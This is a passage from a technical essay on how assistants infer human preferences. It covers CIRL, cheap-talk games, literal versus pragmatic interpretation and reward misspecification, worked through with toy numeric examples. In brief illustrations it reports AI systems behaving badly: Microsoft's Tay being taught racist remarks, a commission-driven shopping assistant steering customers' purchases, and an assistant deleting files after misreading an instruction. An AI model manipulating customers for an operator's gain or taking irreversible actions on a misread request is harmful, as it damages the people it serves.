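People also have more reason to be honest when the demonstration itself has consequences for them. The woman with the thermostat has to spend her trial week at 26 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues give the reward from a person's own demonstration a weight β, which here has nothing to do with rationality. In a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a dishonest demonstration lowers her total reward by at least β, while the robot's response can raise it by at most M, so she has no reason to be dishonest if β is greater than M. Smaller weights help too. In a vote between three options by three people, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to vote strategically falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when β rises from 0 to 1.

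This remedy is weakest where assistants are most useful. In the office example, the person makes two items and the robot makes 90 or 100, so her demonstration has far smaller consequences than the robot's response. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded about 100.

A robot may not learn what is best for a group even if everyone is completely honest. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. If the robot sees only their choices, it learns nothing that favours the middle option, even though nobody has misled or misunderstood anyone.

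### Embarrassing preferences and outside interests

A person may still want to hide something from her own assistant. Suppose good recommendations for romance novels would be worth 5 to a woman, but she would be so embarrassed for the assistant to know her taste that she counts this as a loss of 8. If she buys a few history books to hide her taste, the assistant's recommendations are worth only 1 to her. She prefers 1 to 5 − 8 = −3, so she misleads it.

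Making the assistant care about her embarrassment does not remove this motive. The two would then share the whole reward, including the loss of 8, and she would still do better by misleading it. The argument that she has no motive to mislead also depends on the assumption that the assistant's beliefs matter only through its actions. This holds under the CIRL definition because the reward depends on the state, the actions and θ, but not on the assistant's belief. If she just keeps her novels out of sight, and the assistant knows she keeps some things private, she is withholding information without misrepresenting anything.

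Many assistants also have an operator, a company that runs them and sets their goals. Suppose a shopping assistant earns its operator a commission and always suggests laptops priced just below the customer's stated budget. A customer who could pay 900 dollars has good reason to say her budget is 600. The assistant does not share her reward, so her situation is closer to bargaining than to CIRL.

The operator can also misrepresent what customers want. It might tell the assistant that customers who ask for "something reliable" want an extended warranty, knowing that most of them don't. A customer who uses the phrase sincerely then gets a warranty she doesn't want, because the operator's misrepresentation caused a miscommunication between her and the assistant. If the assistant understands her and sells her the warranty anyway, its beliefs are accurate and the fault is in its objective.

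Fickinger and colleagues find both kinds of conflict in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Microsoft wanted it to talk like a normal person, most users wanted entertainment, and a group of pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. Within 24 hours, the pranksters had taught it to make racist comments.

### How a small conflict of interest limits communication

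*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information a speaker can convey to a listener when their interests conflict. It models cheap talk, meaning messages that affect the speaker and listener only through the listener's response.

Suppose a landlord's heating assistant controls a tenant's radiator. Let t be the best setting after accounting for the cost of fuel. Only the tenant knows t, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The assistant chooses a setting a, and its loss is (a − t)², which is smallest when a equals t. The tenant does not pay for the fuel and wants a little more heat, so her loss is (a − t − b)², where b = 0.1 is her bias.

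If the assistant took her reports literally, she would report t + 0.1. If it allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, she would add 0.2, so no code that gives every t its own message is stable. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the assistant can learn from her message only which of a limited number of intervals contains t.

For losses of this form, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, two intervals fit if their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7. The tenant says "low" if t is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the assistant responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At t = 0.3 she would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to move the boundary. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8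 = 1.2, but only 1 is available, so a third message is impossible.

The tenant suffers from this as well:

| What her messages reveal | Assistant's average loss | Tenant's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact value of t | 0 | 0.010 |
| Whether t is below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

She would be better off on average if she could commit to being honest. But if the assistant trusted her, she would gain by asking for a little more, so it can't. A third message becomes possible only if her bias is below 1/12, and if her bias is 1/4 or more, her messages reveal nothing.

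### Shared interests without shared meaning

If the bias is zero, as CIRL assumes, the tenant can report t exactly and has no reason to do otherwise. However, as in the earlier lava example, there is also an equilibrium in which she talks at random and the assistant ignores her, because neither can do better by changing alone. As Sobel (2007) notes in *Signaling Games*, communication can break down completely even between players with identical interests.

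The philosopher David Lewis studied such games to explain how signals acquire meanings. In his example, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) present it in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a church official uses lanterns to tell Paul Revere whether British troops are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. The three cases are equally likely, and both men earn 8 if Revere responds correctly and 0 otherwise. With an agreed code, they always earn 8. If the lanterns mean nothing, Revere can only guess, and they earn 8/3 on average. This outcome is also an equilibrium, and Blume and colleagues explain that the usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not exclude it. Lewis thought people reach a working code through explicit agreement, a focal point or precedent.

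In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticise economists for sometimes assuming that talk generally leads to efficient results and at other times assuming that it is never credible. The lantern example contradicts the first assumption, and the example of the tenant with a small bias contradicts the second.

As signals, ordinary actions have an advantage over lanterns, button presses and words because they are useful in themselves. A woman who wants coffee walks to the kitchen even if her robot ignores her. Her walk therefore carries information about what she wants, and the robot would do better to pay attention to it.

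### A sincere instruction that goes wrong

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to "clean up this folder". Before she speaks, she is equally likely to want the files deleted or archived. She uses this phrase with probability 0.2 when she wants them deleted and 0.6 when she wants them archived, but the assistant assumes that these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. They both receive a reward of 1 if the assistant acts correctly, −3 if it deletes files she wanted archived, and −1 if it archives files she wanted deleted.

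By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief that she wants deletion is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

It therefore expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 from deleting the files. With her real probabilities, the belief would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the two actions would look very different:

| Basis for the belief | Belief in "delete" | Expected value of deleting | Expected value of archiving |
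| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant's reading of the phrase | 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Her real use of the phrase | 0.25 | −2 | 0.5 |
| No phrase at all | 0.50 | −1 | 0 |

The assistant deletes the files, which has a true expected value of −2. If it had ignored her phrase, it would have archived them, which was worth 0.5. Its arithmetic is correct and it is trying to help, and they both lose equally from the mistake. If she had known what it believed, she would have corrected it at once.

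According to the no-motive argument, she will choose the phrase that serves her best, but she can do this only if she knows how the assistant will interpret each one. An optimal pair of policies in CIRL includes that knowledge, because she and the assistant agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell shows how much this knowledge matters in a game where a person helps a robot choose between options of unknown value. If the person treats her actions purely as a code for what she has learned, the two can achieve the best possible learning performance, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her actions by a different rule.

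### Exaggeration that both sides understand

Sobel observes that lies need not prevent the exchange of information if the listener fully expects them. Someone who says she is dying for a coffee is lying by Sobel's definition, but she misleads nobody who knows how people talk. In a cheap-talk game, swapping the messages around in any way leaves every outcome the same, as long as both players follow the new code.

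Suppose a woman rates every film two points higher than she thinks it deserves, and her assistant subtracts two points. The assistant then has an accurate belief about her opinion, so this is neither miscommunication nor misrepresentation. If the highest rating is 10, though, her habit loses some information, because films that deserve 8, 9 or 10 all get the same score.

The tenant's exaggeration was unstable because she wanted more heat than the assistant thought right, so each correction gave her a reason to exaggerate further. The woman who rates films wants the assistant to learn her real opinion, so once it has learned to subtract two points, she has no reason to add a third. Her habit would still cause miscommunication with a new assistant that took her ratings literally. She would be misrepresenting her opinion if she added the two points to make the assistant overrate her friend's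 films in its suggestions to other people.

### Where sincere failures come from

Sincere failures can be sorted by the premise of the model that breaks, and the folder can illustrate each kind.

- **The meaning of the signal.** The woman and the assistant use "clean up" differently. An assistant can also misread an action by mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching, or teaching for ordinary behaviour.
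- **The assistant's model of the person and her world.** She deletes three files and leaves the rest, so the assistant concludes that she wants to keep them. In fact, she does not have permission to delete them.
- **The person's own knowledge.** She tells the assistant to delete the folder, in words that nobody could misread, because she thinks it contains only duplicates. It contains the only copies.

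If the assistant had asked "Do you mean delete or archive?", it would have learned what she meant by "clean up". The same question would not save the only copies, because she would sincerely answer "delete". To save them, the assistant would have to tell her what was in the folder.

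## Misjudging whether a person is trying to teach

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan describe a robot that follows a woman through a park to learn where it may walk. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it starts with even odds that the grass is too. The woman keeps to the pavement. The example shows how much the robot's conclusion about the grass depends on whether it thinks she is teaching.

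A literal robot assumes that she is just walking. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, both routes suit her equally well and she takes the pavement half the time. The robot's belief that the grass is allowed is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching. It expects that if the grass were allowed, she would walk on it every time, because only walking on it would show the robot that it is allowed. When she stays on the pavement, the robot's probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.

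Either robot can misjudge her. If she is teaching, the literal robot draws too weak a conclusion, because it still gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed, which she has ruled out. If she is just walking and the grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot wrongly becomes certain that it is forbidden, because she happened to choose one of two equally good routes. Since the robot now gives zero probability to the grass being allowed, it could not correct the mistake even if she crossed the lawn the next day.

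### Four pairings in order

The difference between 1/3 and 0 matters only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot then has a parcel to deliver. Crossing the grass is worth 3 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and going round is worth 0. The robot should cross if it believes the probability that the grass is allowed is above 1/4. Both robots cross after seeing her on the grass, but only the literal robot crosses after seeing her on the pavement.

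| Person | Robot | Worth if grass is allowed | Worth if forbidden | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every game where the person and the assistant share a payoff, whether that payoff is reward or the accuracy of the assistant's inference. Let U(H,R) be the payoff when person H is paired with assistant R. H₀ is the literal person, H₁ the teaching person, R₀ the literal assistant, and R₁ the pragmatic assistant. The proof uses two facts.

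- Each assistant is a best response to the person it expects. R₁ therefore earns at least as much with H₁ as R₀ does, and R₀ earns at least as much with H₀ as R₁ does.
- With a literal assistant, the person's teaching earns at least as much as her literal behaviour. She need not teach well, and she may be irrational in any way that respects this condition.

Together they give

U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁).

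The first and last inequalities follow from the first fact, and the middle one follows from the second. So a literal assistant with a teaching person never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal person. The two can tie, for example if the answer makes no difference to anything the assistant could do.

The literal assistant therefore also has the better worst case. Its lower payoff is U(H₀,R₀), while the pragmatic assistant can always do as badly as U(H₀,R₁), which is no higher. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how many people teach, which the theorem does not give. In the park, if a share q of walkers are teaching, the pragmatic robot earns 0.75 + 0.75q on average and the literal one earns 1, so the pragmatic robot does better when more than a third of walkers teach.

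### People asked to teach

Milli and Dragan took their evidence about real people from an earlier experiment, reported in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). In it, 60 people steered a marker across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Each participant played all eight versions and knew which colours were safe in each. Half earned money only for their own points. The researchers told the other half that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to their bonus.

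The second group did teach, visiting a greater variety of safe colours and often looping back over them. They returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times in the first group, and earned just as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from their paths than from the first group's. This supports the second fact in the proof, that teaching helps even an assistant that does not expect it.

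Milli and Dragan gave the recorded paths to a literal and a pragmatic assistant, each of which had to pick the most probable of the eight reward functions. The literal assistant used the Boltzmann model. The pragmatic one assumed that at each step a teacher maximises

reward + κ × (rise in a literal assistant's belief in the truth),

again with some noise, where κ sets how much she cares about teaching.

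As the theorem predicts, the literal assistant did significantly better with people who had been asked to teach than the pragmatic assistant did with people who had not. But when both interpreted the paths of people asked to teach, where the pragmatic assistant should have had the advantage, the literal one did slightly, though not significantly, better. The pragmatic assistant did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so it lost its expected advantage with real teachers because they did not.

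### Half-hearted teachers

The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the literal group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching group, perhaps because some of the people asked to teach had simply played the game. Milli and Dragan therefore simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal one. The pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

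People might also switch in and out of teaching along a single path. In a second simulation, the person followed the teaching model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. For the teaching group as a whole, α = 0.5 fitted best, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1. This is probably because each pure model gives some real moves almost no probability, and one such move ruins the fit of a whole path. Mixing in a little of the other model limits the damage. The pragmatic assistant was still right 97% of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time when each had the value that best fitted one of the real participants, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than uniform mixing did.

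These simulations explain only part of the result. A pragmatic assistant with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, but on the real paths it did not. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that neither simulation includes. Ho and colleagues found one such departure in another experiment in the same paper, in which people had to show an observer which of three squares was the goal. For one of the squares, their model predicted that teaching and ordinary play would look the same. But teachers swerved on their way to it more often than ordinary players did, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it.

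### Better prediction, worse inference

The pragmatic assistant's guesses did not improve when Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which fitted the teaching group much better. Milli and Dragan also prove, with a small example, that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring the preferences behind it.

The numbers in their abstract example can also describe a kitchen. An assistant has a record of where a woman went first on nine mornings. On the three mornings when she wanted tea, she went to the tea caddy twice and the kettle once. On the six mornings when she wanted coffee, she went to the kettle twice and the coffee tin four times. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same for tea but reverses the frequencies for coffee, giving the kettle 2/3 and the tin 1/3. Model A gives the whole record four times the probability that model B does.

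Now the assistant has to infer the drink from her first move, starting at even odds. Going to the caddy or the tin reveals the drink under both models. When she goes to the kettle, the odds stay even under model A, while the probability of coffee rises to 2/3 under model B. She went to the kettle on three mornings and wanted coffee on two of them. The assistant therefore assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125 with model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148 with model B, so its inferences are better with model B even though model B is the worse predictor.

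Part of this comes from the assistant's prior. The woman wanted coffee on two mornings out of three, but the assistant assumed even odds, and model B's mistake happens to compensate for that. With a prior of 2/3 for coffee, model A scores 0.148 and model B only 0.128. The tile experiment did not have this flaw, since every participant played each of the eight reward functions once. But even when the prior is right, one imperfect model can predict a person's behaviour better than another and still infer her preferences less accurately. It may predict well because it captures habits, such as how often she dawdles, that are the same whatever she wants and so carry no information about her preferences. Milli and Dragan suggest that this may help explain their result, because the teaching model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did. Designers could instead fit the model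 to maximise the accuracy of its inferences, but this is a harder optimisation problem, because every score then depends on all the candidate reward functions.

### How people interpret each other

People also interpret each other's actions, so testing them can help show whether the weakness lies in pragmatic interpretation itself or in one computer model of it. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. They told some observers that the person was trying to show them the answer, whether or not this was true. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the path came from the teaching group, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told to expect teaching. The small benefit of being told this did not differ detectably between real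 teaching and ordinary play.

So the lowest-ranked pairing, a pragmatic interpreter with a literal person, did no measurable harm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the literal interpreter makes the best use of what it sees. Observers who received no hint may have paid less attention, or some may have guessed that they were watching a lesson. Still, the result suggests that people can expect teaching without doing as badly as Milli and Dragan's pragmatic assistant when the person isn't teaching.

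A robot can be less brittle if it remains unsure whether the person is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) built a simulated observer that uses a person's path to infer both the rewards and whether the person is teaching. It gave the teaching group a higher probability of intending to teach, and it learned more from their paths than from ordinary ones. In the park, a robot that thinks she is equally likely to be teaching or not would expect her to take the pavement a quarter of the time if the grass were allowed. After seeing her there, it would put the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so it could still learn from what she does next.

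How well this works depends on whether teaching looks different from ordinary behaviour. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people take a movement to be communicative if it would be an unlikely way to get anything done, and especially if it is repetitive. The loops over the coloured tiles fit that description. In the park, the robot must rely mostly on its prior, because a walk along the pavement looks like ordinary behaviour.

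When both sides know that one of them is trying to help, the pragmatic model can describe people very well. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people place keys on trays to show a newcomer which key opened which door. Another 50 people, who knew that someone had arranged the room to help them, then judged what each key opened. The designers' choices correlated at 0.95 with a pragmatic model's predictions and at 0.32 with a literal model's. For the newcomers' judgements, the figures were 0.95 and 0.91. Ying and colleagues fitted the model settings to these same answers, and even so, some designers in one layout simply put the key where it was convenient. The experiment also leaves out the doubt about her intentions that causes the trouble in the park.

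People who are clearly trying to communicate may still not do it in the way a model predicts. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2021) analysed the choices of 21 students who could either walk to a target themselves or send a helper one word about it, such as "circle". In some trials, a barrier made the only other circle hard for the helper to reach. The students then sent the word that had become the best signal 91% of the time, apparently trusting the helper to infer that it wasn't meant to go to the blocked object. A standard model of pragmatic speech never produced that word, because it treated both objects as equally likely interpretations. An assistant built on this model would wrongly predict that people would avoid the word.

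### The case for control

Lazarski and Fisac accept that pragmatic assistants may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person, but reply that such an assistant responds more to her actions and so leaves her more control. Their building task, in which a woman and a robot complete either a low or a tall shape, allows a direct comparison with the ranking. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape and the robot knows this. The inference ceiling described earlier then limits the literal robot, which completes the tall shape whatever the woman does. With perfectly rational players, the payoffs are as follows.

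| Person | Robot | She wants the low shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages match Milli and Dragan's order exactly, but the column for the low shape supports Lazarski and Fisac. The mathematics is not in dispute. Milli and Dragan take her behaviour as given and ask what the pair will earn, while Lazarski and Fisac ask what she could obtain if she chose her actions with the robot in mind.

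The two standards differ most for unusual wishes. If a share b of people want the low shape, with b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if the share of people who teach is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is half for b = 0.2 and about 98% for b = 0.01. So the rarer the low shape is, the more people must teach for the pragmatic robot to earn more on average, although the few who want the low shape can never get it from the literal robot.

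One of the mistakes is also easier for her to correct. If she wanted the tall shape and got the low one from the pragmatic robot, she can put her block on top next time, though she first has to notice what went wrong and work out how the robot interprets her. She has no better move to try if she wanted the low shape from the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac's claim that control survives an inaccurate model goes further than their theorems, which assume that she teaches in the way the robot expects.

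### An experiment that could decide it

Lazarski and Fisac tested no people, and the participants in the tile experiment never saw what an observer had concluded from their moves, so neither study shows whether people learn to steer a pragmatic assistant once they can see its responses. A new experiment could have participants build a long series of shapes with either a literal or a pragmatic robot, with the low shape assigned one time in five. The experimenters could tell half of each group how the robot interprets a block, which would separate people who don't know how to teach it from people who don't bother.

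In the building task, a literal person who wants the tall shape puts her block on top half the time. If people who want the low shape always put theirs at the side, the pragmatic robot earns more on average once those who want the tall shape start with the top more than 75% of the time. If participants passed 75% after a few shapes without any explanation, the pragmatic robot would be better by both standards. If they stayed near 50%, people would have the control that Lazarski and Fisac describe, but few would use it.

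The same experiment could test Milli and Dragan's own proposal to help people become better teachers instead of making robots more pragmatic. They suggest that simpler robots may even be better if people find them easier to teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) offers a suitable design. Participants give a simulated robot arm ten demonstrations of a pushing task, go through a phase in which the robot guides their teaching, and then give ten more demonstrations. Finally, they teach it a task for which they have had no guidance, which tests whether what they learned about teaching carries over.

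## Errors in the assistant's model of options, goals and the environment

An assistant can judge correctly whether a person is teaching and still misread her, because her actions also depend on her situation. The assistant may be wrong about the options she had, what she could want, or how the world works. In these cases she acts sincerely and the assistant reasons correctly, but from a false assumption.

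### Options she did not have

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice the cheaper pack beside it, which has more peanuts but a dull wrapper. Her robot assumes she considered both and concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

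The Boltzmann formula sums over her choice set, meaning everything she could have taken, so a robot that assumes the wrong set will get the sum wrong.

Suppose a shop sells peanuts in packs at $2, $4 and $6. The robot starts with even odds that the shopper is thrifty, so that each dollar spent is worth −1 to her, or that she likes spending, so that each dollar is worth 1. It assumes β = 1. She is in fact thrifty.

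| Packs she can see | She takes | Packs the robot thinks she can see | Robot's belief that she is thrifty | Belief with the right set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2, $4, $6 | $2 | $2, $4 | 88% | 98% |
| $4, $6 | $4 | $2, $4, $6 | 50% | 88% |
| $4, $6 | $4 | $2, $4 | 12% | 88% |

When her favourite pack is in both sets, the error makes the robot only a little less confident. When she cannot see the $2 pack but the robot thinks she can, it sees the $4 pack she chose as a mid-priced option and learns nothing from her choice. If the robot also doesn't know about the $6 pack, it thinks she picked the most expensive pack on offer and becomes 88% sure that she likes spending.

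Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations on four grids with patches of lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. When the best option was in both the person's real set and the robot's assumed set, the average loss was between −0.04 and 0.04. When it was only in the robot's set, the average loss was 0.23 if that set also contained all the person's real options, and 2.06 if it lacked some of them. The median loss was zero in every case, so a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7, account for the high average.

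They also prove that such errors can cancel out. Suppose she would choose the same option from her set and the robot's, and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the two swapped. The robot then gains in one case what it loses in the other, so its average loss is zero. This explains why the mild cases are mild on average, though a robot in a single home may always face the same pair in the order that causes a loss.

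These simulations used random choice sets, but people don't overlook options at random. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as an endpoint. The robot treated the goal as one source of reward among several. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person overlooked it and took a long route through some lava. The robot interpreted this as a rejection of the safe route and drew badly wrong conclusions.

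Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. In the table, adding the $6 pack to the robot's set raises its belief from 12% to 50%. But the extra options must include some worse than what the shopper took. In the original peanut example, the robot's set was already larger than hers, but the robot still got her preferences backwards because its set contained nothing worse than the pack she bought. The reverse error, where she takes something the robot thought impossible, is the easiest to detect. The robot then knows that its model is wrong and can fall back on a safe policy.

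### Goals the assistant has not considered

The assistant may know all of a person's options and still have no θ in Θ that describes what she wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past a woman. It comes too close, so she pushes it away. The robot's reward function has a term for the arm's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, and the robot learns that she wants cups carried near the table.

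Keeping a belief over many candidates doesn't prevent this. Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the members of Θ, so one of them comes out ahead even if all are wrong. The clue is that her push was a poor way to lower the arm. Say she pushed with a force of 4 sideways and 3 downwards. Someone who wanted only to lower the arm by that much would have pushed straight down with a force of 3. Bobu and colleagues estimate how rational her push looks with the formula

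β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is her push, u* is the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. With k = 2, the squared forces are 25 and 9, and β̂ is about 0.06. If she had pushed 3 downwards and only 0.5 sideways, β̂ would have been 4. A low value suggests that she was correcting something the robot doesn't know about, so it should learn little from the push.

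They tested this with 12 participants who corrected a real robot arm by hand. In the two tasks where the robot knew about the feature that needed correcting, the method made no detectable difference. In the two where it did not, the arm's path was significantly closer to the one participants were aiming for, and participants reported having less unintended learning to undo.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to demonstrations by having the robot keep a joint belief over θ and β. In the corridor with coffee at one end and a parcel at the other, suppose the woman is looking for an earring she dropped. From square 3, she steps left, right, left and right again. A robot that fixes β at 1 can only compare coffee with the parcel, and it assigns the parcel a probability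 of 57%. A robot that starts with even odds between β = 1 and β = 0 assigns a probability of 82% to β = 0 after these four steps. Her steps look random with respect to both goals, which is a good reason to doubt that she has either.

The method fails if the earring is by the front door and she walks straight to it, because this looks exactly like fetching the parcel. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit. The more candidates Θ contains, the more often one of them happens to fit, and the robot attributes the small remaining mismatch to noise. It then needs much more input, from varied situations, before every candidate fails. The robot also cannot tell from a low β whether it is missing a goal or the person is just clumsy, or what the missing goal might be.

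### A wrong picture of the world

The assistant may also be wrong about what a person's actions lead to. Suppose a woman values walking to work at 7, taking an on-time bus at 12 and taking a late bus at 0. She knows the bus is late half the time, so taking it is worth 6 on average, and she walks. Her assistant relies on old records and thinks the bus is on time 90% of the time. It concludes that she values an on-time bus at less than 7.8, since otherwise she would take it. If it considers every value from 0 to 7.8 equally likely, it expects a ride on a new line that is always on time to be worth only 3.9 to her. It will therefore advise her to walk, although the ride would be worth 12.

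Misjudging how far ahead a person plans has a similar effect. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulate a person on a grid who plans at most four steps ahead. She heads for a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. A robot that assumes she looked further infers that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one. Across random decision processes and a driving task, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed reward inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the robot knew the right model.

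### How much error each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate determine exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. They assume that the assistant sees the person's complete policy, so any error in what it infers must come from the model.

An assistant that assumes the Boltzmann model still recovers the right optimal policies for a person who doesn't follow it, as long as her best action in each situation is also her most likely one and she takes every action at least occasionally. The woman in the earlier example values walking at 10, the bus at 9 and a taxi at 0. Suppose she walks on 50% of days, takes a taxi on 30% because taxis wait outside her door, and takes the bus on 20%. With β = 1, the assistant infers that a taxi is worth ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.5 less than walking and the bus ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.9 less. It correctly concludes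 that walking is best, but it wrongly ranks the taxi above the bus, so if roadworks close the footpath, it will call a taxi when she would have preferred the bus.

β is the only thing the assistant can get wrong and still rank every policy correctly, because an error in β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Overestimating β is still harmful in practice, as found earlier, because a real assistant sees only some of the human's actions, and an inflated β makes it too sure of what they mean.

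The perfect-optimality model tolerates no error. For example, if the assistant expects the human to take every action tied for best, but she sticks to one out of habit, it wrongly concludes that the others are worse.

Both models also require the correct transition function and discount factor. A nearly correct value need not lead to nearly correct policies, although Skalse and Abate presumed in that earlier paper that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assistant's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can reach 0.5 or come arbitrarily close to it. On the paper's scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), 0.5 is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. This requires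 only that actions affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition function, even one affecting a single action in a single state.

The cause is the same as in the earlier café example, where a huge bonus for entering the café and a huge penalty for leaving it cancelled exactly at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.91. If the woman's discount factor is 0.91 and the assistant assumes 0.9, it may infer such a bonus and penalty from her behaviour. They don't cancel at her real discount factor, so the assistant would send her straight to the office when she would rather stop for coffee.

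This ambiguity would have been harmless if the assistant had assumed the correct discount factor. When the assumed factor is wrong, the reward functions that fit her behaviour include pairs that rank her options in almost opposite ways, with a distance close to 1 between them. Her true reward function must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of the two, and the assistant cannot tell from her behaviour which one to avoid.

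Another of their theorems covers any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. For these models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance of 1 or close to it. Such an error can arise just because the assistant has seen too little of her behaviour. Suppose one person values coffee 0.01 more than tea and another values tea 0.01 more than coffee. With β = 1, the first chooses coffee 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an assistant whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can infer the opposite preference.

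### How realistic the worst cases are

In the tea and coffee example, a mistake reduces the reward by only 0.01 a cup. Skalse and Abate agree that rewards this close to zero are unlikely and that the example is not too concerning by itself. But they argue that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not remove the problem, because most of a large reward function may have no effect on behaviour, like the bonus and penalty at the café, and the part that does may still be tiny. Setting a minimum for only the part that affects behaviour would avoid the theorem as stated, but the assistant would have to know that the person's preferences met it.

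A broader objection is that all these results, like the earlier ones about changed environments, describe worst cases. A model counts as unsafe if it fails for even one pair of reward functions, however strange. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the analysis to likely reward functions, which could exclude the extreme rewards in the café example.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, defend a more hopeful view, but they begin with a bad case of their own. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assistant's model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes her behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant observed. In their illustration, she favours a tiny interval around the observed action by a factor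 of a billion, but only if θ is below 0.001. They consider this unlikely in practice.

They then prove that, under two assumptions, a better model of the person guarantees a better bound on the error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

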